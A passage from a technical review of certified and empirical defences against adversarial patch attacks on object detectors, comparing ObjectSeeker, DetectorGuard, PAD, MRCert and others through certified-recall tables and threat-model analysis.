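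| Long side divided by short side (n) | Over-patch certified recall, aspect ratio n:1 | Over-patch certified recall, aspect ratio 1:n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (square) | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| 16 | 21.3% | 18.3% |

The same 120 masks produced all nine results, whereas *PatchCleanser* needed separate masks for six rectangles to cover patches of unknown shape.

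Certified recall is 18.0% for the square but 16.8% for the 1:4 rectangle, so the square's figure slightly overstates robustness against an attacker who can choose the patch's shape. If R contains all nine shapes, an object must be certified against every one of them, so certified recall can be at most 16.8%. It may be lower, because different objects may fail against different shapes.

### Small objects

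Some objects are so small that an over-patch can cover them completely. In COCO, 47.2% of the objects occupy less than 1% of the image, compared with 9.7% in VOC. If none of these small objects can be certified, the certified objects make up 15.5 / 52.8, or about 29%, of the larger objects in COCO and 18.0 / 90.3, or about 20%, of those in VOC. Small objects could therefore explain why COCO has the lower over-patch figure, although the comparison is rough because the results for the two datasets are at different levels of clean recall.

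KITTI has both the highest far-patch figure and the lowest over-patch figure in the table. Its many distant road users are probably one reason. Xiang and Mittal found that 44.6% of KITTI's objects cover less than 0.6% of the image.

Certified recall tends to be higher for larger VOC objects, and size matters most for over-patches. Xiang and Mittal find the same trend for their earlier defence and consider it encouraging, because missing a large nearby object is more serious than missing a small distant one.

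That is reasonable for a patch elsewhere in the scene, but a patch attached to the object takes up more of the image as the camera approaches. The 40 cm cardboard plate from the early surveillance attack covers about a fifth of a box around a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide. Once that box fills more than about 5% of the image, the plate exceeds 1% of the image, and a certificate against a 1% square no longer covers it.

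### How much of the object has to be detected

KITTI's far-patch figure of 82.3% can exceed the clean recall of 80% because T = 0 accepts a box that overlaps the object only slightly. Raising T requires more overlap, but the bound L can never exceed the filtering threshold τ. With the default τ = 0.6, no object passes at T = 0.6 or above, even if the detector draws a perfect box under every mask.

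Xiang and colleagues also report certified recall averaged over the range of T, for YOLOR on VOC. Since roughly the upper 40% of the range contributes nothing, the average can be at most about 60% of the figure at T = 0:

| Patch location | Certified recall at T = 0 | Highest possible average | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 58.9% | 35.3% | 34.5% |
| Close | 46.7% | 28.0% | 25.7% |
| Over | 18.0% | 10.8% | 4.35% |

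For far patches, the average is close to its maximum, so nearly all the objects that pass at T = 0 must still pass at values of T just below 0.6. This means the detector usually finds the whole object rather than just a sliver. The zero at T = 0.6 comes from the pruning rule and does not reflect the detector's performance.

The over-patch average is well below its maximum. An attacker can put the patch at the centre of the object, and any mask that removes it then hides more than half of the object. If the detector draws its box around only the visible part, L is below 0.3. An over-patch certificate at T = 0 is therefore a much weaker assurance than a far-patch certificate at the same threshold.

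The IoU variant of *ObjectSeeker* gives a stronger guarantee against far patches, because it limits how oversized a box can be. These are its results for a certified IoU above 0.5, next to the standard far-patch figures:

| Dataset | Detector | Standard version, T = 0 | IoU variant, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | YOLOR | 58.9% | 48.3% |
| VOC | Swin | 68.0% | 34.9% |
| COCO | YOLOR | 41.5% | 37.8% |
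| COCO | Swin | 34.9% | 28.6% |

On VOC, Swin is ahead under the looser criterion and behind under the stricter one. The variant's filter allows another box to replace a good one if their IoU is above 0.8, so the good box needs an IoU of more than 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 with the object. Swin may find more objects under the masks but draw fewer boxes that are this accurate. The choice of detector for *ObjectSeeker* therefore depends on how precise the boxes need to be.

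For close patches and over-patches, Xiang and colleagues describe an IoU guarantee as significantly harder to achieve and leave it to future work.

### How DetectorGuard works

The comparison in the 2022 evaluation is with DetectorGuard, which Xiang and Mittal published a year earlier. It adds a second network to an ordinary detector and checks whether the two agree:

1. The ordinary detector draws its boxes on the full image.
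2. The second network, BagNet-33, divides the image into overlapping areas of 33 × 33 pixels and extracts features from each.
3. A classifier slides a window over these features and scores each window for every object class and for background. DetectorGuard adds up the scores at each location, keeps the highest score for any object class and marks the location if that score exceeds a threshold.
4. Each detected box erases the marks inside it.
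5. If the remaining marks form a dense cluster, DetectorGuard raises an alert and withholds all the boxes. Otherwise it outputs the boxes from step 1.

Suppose a patch makes the ordinary detector miss a dog. The second network still marks the dog's location, and DetectorGuard raises an alert because no box erases the marks. If the attacker plants a box to erase them, that box has to overlap the dog, so the output shows that something is there.

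The second network resists the patch because each feature depends on an area only 33 pixels wide. For an image resized to 416 × 416 pixels, it produces a grid of 48 × 48 features whose areas start 8 pixels apart. A patch p pixels wide can affect at most (p + 33 − 1) / 8 features along each axis, rounded up. A 32-pixel patch can therefore affect at most 8 features along each axis, or 64 of the 2,304 in total. DetectorGuard also replaces negative feature scores with zero, so a patch cannot push the affected scores below zero to hide an object.

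Small areas also make objects harder to recognise, and the second network misses many of them. When it misses an object that the ordinary detector finds, DetectorGuard still outputs the detector's box. These misses therefore do little harm on clean images, but an object without enough marks can't be certified.

None of the five steps uses the patch's dimensions or positions. Only the certification procedure does, so DetectorGuard also combines patch-agnostic inference with patch-specific certification. This doesn't contradict Xiang and colleagues' claim to be first, which concerns masking. However, Xiang and Mittal chose the window size partly for good certified recall, which they measured against a 32-pixel patch.

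The result depends on how the second network combines its features. Xiang and Mittal also tried the masking method from *PatchGuard*, which needs information about the patch during inference. It lowered over-patch certified recall on VOC from 8.3% to 4.7% with a simulated detector that makes no mistakes on clean images.

### Why an alert is a weaker promise

*CrossCert* (2024) defines two kinds of guarantee that an image classifier can have for a clean image. In certified detection, every attacked version of the image that changes the label also triggers a warning. ("Detection" here means detecting the attack, not objects.) In certified recovery, every attacked version keeps the same label. For object detectors, DetectorGuard offers certified detection and *ObjectSeeker* offers certified recovery.

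A defence that always recovers the object also meets the first definition, since it never needs to warn. The reverse is true only if we accept an image-sized box in place of each alert. An alert indicates that something may be wrong, but not where the pedestrian is, and when DetectorGuard alerts, it also withholds the boxes around all the other objects. The guarantee doesn't limit how often an attacker can cause alerts, so someone who can't hide a pedestrian may still be able to stop the system from reporting boxes.

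How much this matters depends on who receives the alert. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could hand control back to its driver, but they call correct predictions without abstention the more desirable goal.

Alerts can also occur without an attack, when the second network marks a piece of background or the ordinary detector misses a real object. Xiang and colleagues ran DetectorGuard on the same data and with the same detectors as *ObjectSeeker*. DetectorGuard can't certify class labels, so they used a version of *ObjectSeeker* that ignores labels when pruning boxes. The table shows the results with YOLOR for a 1% square patch.

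| Dataset | Patch location | ObjectSeeker, labels ignored | DetectorGuard | DetectorGuard's false alerts on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Far | 61.9% | 32.7% | 5.2% |
| | Close | 49.8% | 25.1% | |
| | Over | 21.5% | 12.0% | |
| COCO | Far | 44.6% | 13.7% | 2.4% |
| | Close | 31.8% | 8.0% | |
| | Over | 18.1% | 3.0% | |
| KITTI | Far | 82.6% | 24.2% | 0.2% |
| | Close | 49.0% | 8.3% | |
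| | Over | 10.3% | 0.7% | |

*ObjectSeeker* certifies about twice as many objects on VOC and three to six times as many on COCO. Certifying the class label as well lowers the share it certifies by about three points on these two datasets and barely changes it on KITTI, which has only three classes. It also lowers clean AP with YOLOR by up to half a point. Xiang and colleagues attribute that drop to the detector confusing similar classes, such as motorbikes and bicycles, when a mask hides part of the object.

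Even the lowest false alert rate, 0.2%, could be a nuisance in use. At 10 frames per second, it means one false alert every 50 seconds on average, and each one removes all the boxes from that frame. *ObjectSeeker* never raises alerts. Its mistakes on clean images appear as extra boxes, and the small drop in AP already includes their effect.

The original figures in *DetectorGuard* are not directly comparable with these because Xiang and Mittal tested 500 images per dataset against a 32 × 32 patch, which covers about 0.6% of the resized image, and defined the patch locations differently. With the detector YOLOv4, they certified 24.6% of VOC objects against far patches, 18.6% against close patches and 7.5% against over-patches, with false alerts on 4.0% of clean images. In the later rerun, DetectorGuard had higher certified recall on VOC and COCO despite the larger patch, but lower on KITTI,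 so the rerun does not appear to have consistently put it at a disadvantage.

DetectorGuard is still the better choice where computing power is scarce. If two GPUs run its two networks in parallel, it takes 54.2 ms per VOC image, compared with 54.0 ms for YOLOv4 alone.

### Do the 2022 figures still stand?

Later work on certified robustness has mostly addressed other tasks or attacks. Jacob and colleagues certify which classes are present in an image, but their method does not predict bounding boxes. Zhou and colleagues certify warnings for classifiers.

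*LipSSD* (2026) reviews certified object detection against small changes spread over the whole image. One method, median smoothing, certifies both boxes and labels but runs the detector 2,000 times per image, compared with 121 for *ObjectSeeker* at its default setting. Another uses formal verification to certify a runway detector on crops of 128 × 128 pixels, but according to the review, such verification can't yet handle large detectors and datasets. A guarantee that covers only small changes to each pixel also offers little protection against a patch, whose pixels can change completely.

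Papers from 2025 still treat *ObjectSeeker* as the reference for patches. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports *ObjectSeeker*'s improvement of 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier work and presents no newer result alongside it. Zheng and colleagues compared eleven patch defences, of which only *ObjectSeeker* and DetectorGuard were certified.

In that comparison, DetectorGuard's average precision for persons against one published attack was less than a point below *ObjectSeeker*'s, with both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. One defence can therefore certify far more objects than another without doing much better against a particular attack.

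Zheng and colleagues write that certified defences are limited by a predefined patch size and number of patches. Neither of these two defences needs the patch size to run, so the size limit applies only to their certificates.

*Robust Object Detection under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision* reports "provable robustness" for Ad_YOLO+, a detector trained to recognise patches as well as objects. Such training doesn't by itself prove anything about patches the detector hasn't seen. The paper also measures top-1 accuracy, a standard classifier metric that can't be compared with certified recall.

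These works report no single-patch certified recall newer than the 2022 figures, so those remain the ones to compare with, though they reflect detectors from 2021. With the masks unchanged, replacing YOLOR with Swin raised far-patch certified recall by 9 points on VOC and lowered it by almost 7 on COCO. Algorithm 2 accepts any detector, so a tester could repeat the evaluation with a current one, and the results might differ by at least as much.

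## What a certificate says about an image met in use

The certified recalls in the 2022 evaluation were computed on labelled photographs that had not been attacked. Images from a camera in use have no labels, and any of them may already contain a patch. Xiang and colleagues therefore use Algorithm 2 only for evaluation.

### From the test set to new images

*ObjectSeeker* reaches a certified recall of 58.9% against far patches on VOC, which means that the proof holds for that share of the objects in the test set. Applying the figure to other images is a statistical inference. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) state in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* that this inference requires the new images to be clean and to come from the same distribution as the test images. The test-set share then estimates the probability that a new object would have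 a certificate.

Sampling error is a minor problem. Even if each of VOC's 5,000 or so test images supplied only one independent observation, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. Whether the new images resemble the test images matters much more. *ObjectSeeker*, with the same detector and the same clean recall, certifies a much larger share of objects against far patches in KITTI's street scenes than on VOC. Against over-patches, it certifies a smaller share. A carmaker who relied on the VOC figures would therefore underestimate certified robustness to far patches and overestimate it for over-patches.

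If the condition holds, the figure also covers attacks on new images, because a certificate for a clean image extends to all its attacked versions. If someone adds far patches of the certified size to randomly chosen scenes, the detector should still detect at least about 59% of the objects, in the weak sense of T = 0. But real attackers can choose their scenes. For example, an attacker could photograph a crossing in advance and run Algorithm 2 on the photographs to look for a place where a pedestrian has no certificate.

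Certified recall can't be used to tell whether the detector's output for a single frame is correct. If the output contains no pedestrian, either nobody is there or the patch has hidden a person whose detection isn't certified.

### Reversing the patch

Yatsura and colleagues describe a guarantee for the image that the camera delivers. Call this image x′, and let x be the image the camera would have delivered without the patch. The two differ only inside one patch region, so painting the original pixels back into that region turns x′ into x. In the earlier row of four grey pixels, painting 0.5 and 0.7 back over the middle two reverses the attack. In general, if x′ is in A(x), then x is in A(x′).

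If a defence can prove from x′ alone that its output is the same for every image in A(x′), then its output on x′ equals its output on x, because x is one of those images. This proof is a post-deployment certificate, and it requires neither x nor the location of the patch. It guarantees the output that the clean image would have produced, which may still be wrong. If the model mistakes a litter bin for a child in the clean image, the certified output on x′ contains the same mistake.

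De-randomised smoothing can issue such a certificate without changing its vote. In the CIFAR-10 example, "dog" led by 21 votes and a 5-pixel patch could reduce the lead by at most 16. If an image in use produces that vote and contains at most one patch, no more than 5 pixels wide, its clean version also gets the label "dog".

Yatsura and colleagues apply the argument to semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. Their defence, Demasked Smoothing, works as follows in its most successful version:

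1. Divide the image into columns as wide as the largest expected patch.
2. Make five masked copies, with each column visible in exactly one of them.
3. Let an inpainting model fill in the hidden parts of each copy.
4. Run an ordinary segmentation model on the five results and take a majority vote at each pixel.

A patch overlaps at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If all five copies agree about a pixel, any patch leaves at least three votes unchanged, so the pixel has a certificate. The check uses only the votes, so it works on an unlabelled image.

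Defences that warn about suspicious inputs, such as *PatchCensor* (2021) for image classifiers, can't provide this guarantee. Yatsura and colleagues point out that the guarantee they do offer depends on checking the clean image as well as the attacked one. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a dog correctly, but labels it "cat" when one mask covers the dog's head. An attacker can place a patch where only that mask hides it, and design the patch so that the full image and all the other masked copies are also labelled "cat". Because all the labels agree, the defence accepts the wrong label without a warning.

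### Round-trip certification

A post-deployment certificate is useful only if attacked images can receive one. Demasked Smoothing certifies a pixel only when the votes from its five copies of the image are unanimous. A patch that changes a single vote therefore removes the certificate at that pixel, although the majority may still be right.

A clean image is round-trip certified if it and every attacked version of it receive a certificate. Testers can't generate every attacked version, so Yatsura and colleagues propose a sufficient condition that testers can check on clean images, namely that the output withstands two independent patches. The first patch represents the real attack, and the second represents any further change that the attacked image's certificate must cover.

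For Demasked Smoothing, this takes nine copies instead of five. If all nine agree on the clean image, the first patch leaves at least seven matching votes and the second leaves at least five, which is still a majority. The check used on incoming images must then accept seven matching votes out of nine. Each copy also shows only a ninth of the image, so the inpainting model has more to fill in.

In a small demonstration on ADE20K, a scene dataset with 150 classes, 46.2% of pixels were both correct and certified against a single patch covering 0.5% of the image. Against two patches, each covering 0.1%, the figure was 42.0%. The defense sharply reduced mean IoU on clean images, from 53.1% for the undefended model to 24.9% in the single-patch setting and 19.7% in the two-patch setting.

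The dog in the CIFAR-10 example shows how much stricter the round trip is. Its lead of 21 votes is enough for an ordinary certificate against patches up to 7 pixels wide. For a round trip, the lead has to withstand two patches, each of which can reduce it by 2(p + 3) votes, so the patches can be at most 2 pixels wide. A 5-pixel patch can't change the label, but it can reduce the lead to 5, and an image with that lead gets no certificate.

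### Why double masking can't certify a successful attack

Smoothing defences usually reduce clean accuracy in order to provide certificates, so a masking defence that could certify images met in use would be attractive. *PatchCleanser* certifies a labelled image if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. The correct label is unknown in use, and the obvious substitute is the label the classifier gives the unmasked image. The certificate then requires the classifier to give that same label under every pair of masks.

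Zhou and colleagues prove that this version never certifies a successful attack on an image that it certified when clean. Suppose a clean photograph and all its masked copies are labelled "dog", and a patch changes the label of the full image to "cat". One of the masks hides the patch, so the copy under that mask is the same as before the attack and is still labelled "dog". Certification fails because this label differs from that of the unmasked image. *PatchCleanser* still recovers the label "dog" but can't certify it. Adding more masks to the check doesn't help, because the unmasked image would still be labelled "cat".

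Their defence, MRCert, compares labels differently depending on what it finds. To choose a label, it takes the first of these steps that applies:

1. If every two-mask copy gets the same label as the unmasked image, output that label.
2. If there is a mask whose copy keeps its label under any two further masks, output that copy's label.
3. If there is a pair of masks whose copy keeps its label under any two further masks, output that copy's label.
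4. Otherwise, output the label of the unmasked image.

A label from step 1 gets a certificate if every three-mask copy also agrees with the unmasked image. A label from step 2 gets a certificate if some one-mask copy keeps its label when any three masks are added. Labels from steps 3 and 4 get no certificate.

In the example, step 1 fails because the labels "cat" and "dog" differ. The copy with the patch masked is labeled "dog", and the attacker can no longer affect it. If that copy is still labeled "dog" under any three further masks, MRCert outputs "dog" with a certificate.

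The certificate uses four masks because some images in A(x′) contain both the attacker's patch and a second one elsewhere. One mask hides each patch, and the other two are the further masks that step 3 applies before it accepts a label. A clean image is round-trip certified if every copy of it with four masks applied gets the same label as the unmasked image, since the argument then works whichever mask hides the patch.

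### How many images keep their certificate

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with 16-pixel patches, which cover about 0.5% of the image. The undefended classifier got only 14.6% of the attacked images right. Among the images it got wrong, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%, a share the paper calls the adversarial certified accuracy. For PatchCURE, a 2024 successor to *PatchCleanser*, this share was 0%, as expected from the proof.

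PatchCURE labeled 67.6% of the 500 attacked images correctly, compared with 62.4% for MRCert. But only 12.8% of PatchCURE's answers were both correct and certified, compared with 44.2% of MRCert's. PatchCURE's certified correct answers were all on images where the patch had not fooled the classifier.

The attack targeted the classifier that both defences share and didn't account for how MRCert selects or certifies labels. An attack aimed at the certificate might reduce the 35.1%. Round-trip accuracy doesn't have this weakness, because it counts correctly labelled clean images whose certificate holds under every attack in the threat model. The table gives the results for the full ImageNet validation set. VOT is a smoothing defence to which Zhou and colleagues added the check from Yatsura and colleagues.

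| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 16 pixels | Round-trip, 16 pixels | Certified, 32 pixels | Round-trip, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4–81.6% | 63.5% | impossible | 53.4% | impossible |

MRCert does better than VOT on round trips at both sizes, though the two are nearly equal on CIFAR-10 with 32-pixel patches (28.2% and 28.6%). A certificate only confirms the clean label, so MRCert's higher clean accuracy also makes its certificates more informative.

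For the images that make up the difference between 57.8% and 38.7%, no 16-pixel patch can make MRCert give the wrong label, but one may make it withhold the certificate. A system that brakes or calls an operator whenever a certificate is missing would therefore let an attacker trigger that response.

Certifying the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one RTX 3090, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That speed is similar to that of other certified classifiers but too slow for live video.

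### The patch bound remains

MRCert assumes that each input is either clean or a clean image with one patch from a stated region set, and its masks cover that set. Demasked Smoothing likewise needs an upper limit on patch size. The user can't confirm from the image that the assumption holds. If the defender planned for 16-pixel patches and the attacker uses a 40-pixel one, MRCert may still issue a certificate, but the proof doesn't support it.

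A post-deployment certificate needs such a limit for the same reason as an ordinary one.

Whether inference is patch-agnostic therefore doesn't determine whether the certificate can cover an attacked image in use, since all four combinations exist. De-randomised smoothing has patch-agnostic inference and can certify attacked images. MRCert can certify them too, but only with masks built for a stated patch size. *ObjectSeeker* has patch-agnostic masks, but its published certification procedure works only on labelled test images. *PatchCleanser* needs the patch size to build its masks and can't certify an image when the attack changes the classifier's label.

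### What a detector would need

No published defence appears to offer a post-deployment certificate for object detectors against patches. According to *LipSSD*, detectors are hard to certify partly because the number of boxes varies, and because the guarantee has to account for each box's position and for the thresholds and pruning that follow. Certificates for other kinds of attack avoid parts of this problem. *VerifIoU* (2024) verifies the stability of a single box around a runway and leaves non-maximum suppression to future work. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies detectors that combine camera images with 3D point clouds, but it takes clean inputs and measures the overlap with the true box.

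Certification is more advanced for segmentation, at least against small changes spread over the image. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) constrain a network so that a change of length ε in the image changes its scores by at most Lε. If the best class at a pixel leads the second by a margin M, no change shorter than M / (√2 · L) can alter the label. The margin is available for any image in use, and computing certificates takes less than 0.1 seconds for an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Like other certificates that limit the length of the change, these offer little protection against patches.

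For a detector, the first difficulty is defining what should stay constant. It can't be the complete list of boxes, because a patch can freely add false boxes to the output of *ObjectSeeker*. A certificate could cover one reported box at a time, similar to the pixel-by-pixel approach in segmentation.

Algorithm 2 takes a clean image and a true box b_gt as inputs, but its proof never uses the fact that the image is clean or that b_gt surrounds a real object. One could therefore run it on a frame x′ with a reported box b in place of b_gt. If it returned True, *ObjectSeeker* would output a box with b's label, covering more than a share T of b, for every image in A(x′), including the clean image x. The check would need no extra detector runs, since Algorithm 1 has already processed all the masked images. Xiang and colleagues don't propose this use, and nobody seems to have tested it.

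However, such a certificate would not address hiding attacks, which are the relevant threat here, because a successful one leaves no box to check. It would show that the patch did not create a reported pedestrian, which helps against appearing attacks.

Certifying that a place is empty is harder, and it is impossible for objects small enough to fit inside the patch. As in the two street scenes earlier, a patch could completely cover a real pedestrian or depict one that the detector would report, so the output around x′ is not constant.

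For larger objects, the ordinary certificate shows only that where *ObjectSeeker* reports no "person" box in x′, there is nobody who had a certificate in the clean image. *ObjectSeeker* would have reported a box overlapping any such person. Only 18.0% of VOC objects have a certificate against patches in any position, so a missing box rules out few of the people who might be there.

An attacker could often remove the certificate even from a reported box. In the worked example, the car is at x 200–400 and y 100–300, k = 9, T = 0, and the detector recognises any visible strip. The car has a certificate against a 40 × 40 patch anywhere in the image. If an attacker covers x 205–245 and y 105–145, near the car's top left corner, the car stays in the output. But to certify its box, Algorithm 2 must also check a patch near the opposite corner, at x 355–395 and y 255–295. Every mask that hides this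 second region and leaves some of the car visible also leaves the attacker's patch visible. The attacker may be able to suppress the car in all those masked images, and its box would then get no certificate.

The combined masks that Xiang and colleagues built for two patches would solve this case. One of them leaves only the area between x = 250 and x = 350 visible, which hides both corners and shows half of the car. On 200 VOC photographs, with two patches each covering 0.5% of the image, combined masks gave a certified recall of 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close patches and 5.1% for over-patches, with no loss of clean AP.

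These are the closest available estimates of how many objects would be round-trip certified against one 0.5% patch. They are probably too high, because the trial sampled only a small fraction of the possible positions. Surviving two patches may also not be quite enough for round-trip certification, since the good boxes for different patch positions can support different reported boxes. Against an attacker who can put a patch on the object itself, at most about one object in twenty would be sure to keep its certificate.

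## Attacks outside the certified threat model

A certificate against one square patch covering 1% of the image gives no guarantee against a much larger patch, two patches at once, or a patch that makes the detector report objects that aren't there. *ObjectSeeker* runs the same way in all three cases and may still detect a pedestrian, but nobody has proved that it will, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

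### Two patches

A second patch doesn't always defeat the standard masks. Algorithm 2 needs one good mask that hides everything the attacker controls, so two patches are no worse than a single patch filling the rectangle that encloses both. In the 500 × 500 example with k = 9, the car keeps its certificate at T = 0 if both patches lie to the left of x = 350, because the mask over that side leaves the rightmost quarter of the car visible. The car loses its certificate if one patch is in the top left corner of the image and the other is in the bottom right, even though neither touches the car.

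Xiang and colleagues handle such cases by combining masks in pairs. In their trial on 200 VOC images with two 0.5% squares, certified recall was 51.7% (far), 24.6% (close) and 5.1% (over). Together, the two patches have the same area as the single 1% square, for which over-patch certified recall was 18.0%. The second patch may not explain the whole drop, since the trial also used a third as many lines and far fewer images.

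The trial sampled only (1/50)² of the location pairs, so these figures are estimates and not full certificates. The error from the skipped pairs may be small, though. If the sampled positions form an even grid, they are about seven pixels apart, while ten lines across an image 1000 pixels wide are 91 pixels apart. Most skipped positions would then leave the same masks usable as a sampled position does.

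A tester could also avoid sampling by grouping positions that leave the same masks usable. The small patch in the 500 × 500 example has 361 such groups, so two of these patches require only 361 × 361 = 130,321 checks.

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) object in *SpaNN* that the two-patch version takes a lot of computation and is no longer patch-agnostic. They are right about the computation, but the paired masks still work without knowledge of the patches' size, shape or location. The defender has to know only how many patches to expect, and even that isn't strictly necessary. Running the detector on all 4,356 rectangles that the lines can mark out at k = 10 would give one setting for any number of patches, with about eight times the computation of the two-patch version. Nobody has measured how many false boxes this would add.

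### A patch on every person

*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) tested *ObjectSeeker* on scenes with many patches. The paper introduces a defence of the same name, which regenerates the image with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) and replaces the regions that change most. The test used the 288 test images of INRIA-Person, a pedestrian dataset, with a patch on every person. Ma and colleagues trained three kinds of hiding patch: the type printed on the cardboard plate, natural-looking patches and clothing textures. The height of each patch was 20% or 25% of the diagonal of the person's box.

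Across all these attacks, *ObjectSeeker* has a reported mAP of 49.7%, compared with 68.6% for no defence, 87.2% for PAD and 89.3% for DisPatch. The *ObjectSeeker* figure excludes the detector YOLOv3, on which it was not tested, while the other figures include it. The table gives averages for Faster R-CNN and DETR, the two detectors tested with every defence. Average recall is the share of people found, averaged over several IoU thresholds.

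| Defence | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked | Average recall, clean | Average recall, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 70.4% | 73.0% | 65.5% |
| *ObjectSeeker* | 90.1% | 49.7% | 65.9% | 38.1% |
| PAD | 95.4% | 89.5% | 72.9% | 70.3% |
| DisPatch | 96.0% | 90.4% | 71.7% | 68.8% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the poor result to the number of patches, and the masks do have trouble with scenes that contain several. Suppose three people stand in a row, each with a patch on the chest. A mask that extends from the right far enough to cover all three patches leaves only part of the leftmost person visible, and a mask from the left leaves only part of the rightmost person visible. To find the person in the middle, the detector has to rely on masks that show only heads or only legs.

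Extra patches can't explain why recall is lower with *ObjectSeeker* than without it. The algorithm outputs every base box, so at the same confidence threshold it detects at least as many people as the undefended detector. Recall also fell on images without patches. Something else in the set-up must have removed boxes, perhaps a higher confidence threshold or a limit on the number of boxes per image. So the test probably makes *ObjectSeeker* look worse against several patches than it is.

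In the paper that introduced the *PAD* defence, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found that *ObjectSeeker* scored close to or below the undefended detector. They attribute this to the use of multiple patches and to *ObjectSeeker* covering only hiding attacks. However, two of their attacks place a single patch in the top left corner of each image. Against the larger patch, *ObjectSeeker* raised the mAP of Faster R-CNN only from 3.84% to 4.61%. One possible reason is that the patch creates false boxes, which *ObjectSeeker* passes on with the other base boxes. They report only mAP for this comparison, and mAP doesn't separate false boxes from missed people.

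*ObjectSeeker* offers no protection against appearing attacks, which make a detector report objects that aren't there, and Ma and colleagues left it out of their tests of these attacks. The tests used 873 photographs of printed patches. When the attack aimed at no particular class, it succeeded on 42.4% of the images without a defence, 33.8% with PAD and 24.8% with DisPatch, averaged over three detectors.

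Zheng and colleagues reported a much better result in a comparison of certified and empirical defences that limited each scene to fewer patches. With YOLOv3, *ObjectSeeker*'s average precision for persons was almost the same against two patches (68.91%) as against one (69.16%), compared with 29.83% and 32.20% without a defence. They give no result for three patches, and mention the cost of covering more.

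Byrd Victorica and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of a second patch, because they kept the total area constant, covering 20% of a person's box with one patch or 10% with each of two. They turned *ObjectSeeker* into an alarm that compares the boxes from the masked images with the base boxes. For attacks that hid an object, the alarm's accuracy fell from 67.4% with one patch to 59.8% with two on INRIA-Person, and from 57.6% to 53.3% on VOC. Their own alarm was more accurate with two patches than with one on both datasets. A second patch therefore seems to make the standard masks less useful, though these figures measure how accurately the alarm detects attacks, not how many people *ObjectSeeker* recovers.

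### How PAD looks for patches

PAD does better in these comparisons because it tries to find each patch and remove it, however many there are. Jing and colleagues start from two properties that they expect of every patch. Its content has little to do with its surroundings, and its image quality differs from theirs because it comes from a separate source. PAD uses both:

1. Slide a window across the image and calculate the mutual information between each window and its neighbours. For windows A and B, this is H(B) − H(B|A), the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B.
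2. Compress the image again at several quality levels and measure how much each pixel changes. Regions with a different compression history change by different amounts.
3. Add the two resulting maps with equal weight, keep the highest fifth of the values and remove isolated specks.
4. Divide the image into regions with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, and black out every region that is more than half marked.
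5. Run the ordinary detector on the result.

Jing and colleagues tested PAD against 11 patches, using the same settings throughout and no training on attack examples. Against three printable patches, Faster R-CNN's mAP was 50.0–67.4% without a defence and 84.6–89.0% with PAD. Performance on clean images hardly changed. PAD did worst against a natural-looking patch, locating only 31.2% of its instances and raising mAP from 60.7% to 68.4%.

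PAD has no certificate, and the proof for *ObjectSeeker* doesn't apply to it. That proof requires masks whose positions don't depend on the image, but PAD chooses its masks by analysing the image, including the attacker's pixels. A proof for PAD would have to show that it blacks out every possible pattern in R, and PAD misses some of the patches in its own evaluation.

A defence's performance can also vary with patch size when its settings are fixed. Ma and colleagues found that PAD did better than NutNet at their standard patch size, but worse as the patch grew. When Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels, several defences that had done worse than PAD in digital tests outperformed it. PAD had sometimes misidentified people as patches and blacked them out. It also takes about 30 seconds per image, far longer than *ObjectSeeker*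 on a single GPU.

### The 2025 unified evaluation

Many researchers test their defences with their own choice of patches and settings, which makes scores hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues generated 94 types of patch using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, then pasted them into INRIA-Person and COCO images to create a dataset of 94,000 images. They tested the study's two certified defences only in a smaller comparison with one attack and two detectors.

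Each defense's performance varies widely between attacks. NutNet and PAD have almost the same mean average precision for persons, 76.5% and 76.1%, but NutNet's lowest result is 55.8% and PAD's is 41.0%. Zmask, which looks for unusually strong activity inside the detector's network, averages 56.7% and has a low of 6.4%. An attacker who can try several published patches will use the one that works best, so the lowest result is a better measure of security than the mean.

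Scores also depend on which patches a defence was trained on. SAC, which trains a network to outline patches, scored 4.2% against one pattern designed for clothing. After retraining on the new dataset, which does not contain that pattern, it scored 71.3%. Another trained defence improved only from 18.3% to 22.4% against the same pattern. Training on more varied patches can therefore help against new ones, but how much it helps is hard to predict.

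The 94 patch types target undefended detectors, so the main ranking doesn't measure how well a defence withstands an attacker who knows about it. In separate tests by Zheng and colleagues, adaptive attacks substantially bypassed several defences, including SAC, but not PAD. Zmask and Jedi, which looks for regions with unusually high information content, also held up comparatively well, because patches that evade them tend to lose their effect on the detector. Ma and colleagues, who designed DisPatch, report that patches made to evade it were weaker and that YOLOv3's mAP stayed above 84% with the defence in place. Other attackers may find weaknesses they missed.

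A good benchmark score can be weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who knows how it works. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) reported that attacks designed with knowledge of LGS, which smooths busy regions, easily broke it on image classifiers. Five years later, LGS came fourth of the nine defences in the main ranking by Zheng and colleagues, with a mean of 71.6%.

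### Which claims need tests, proofs or both

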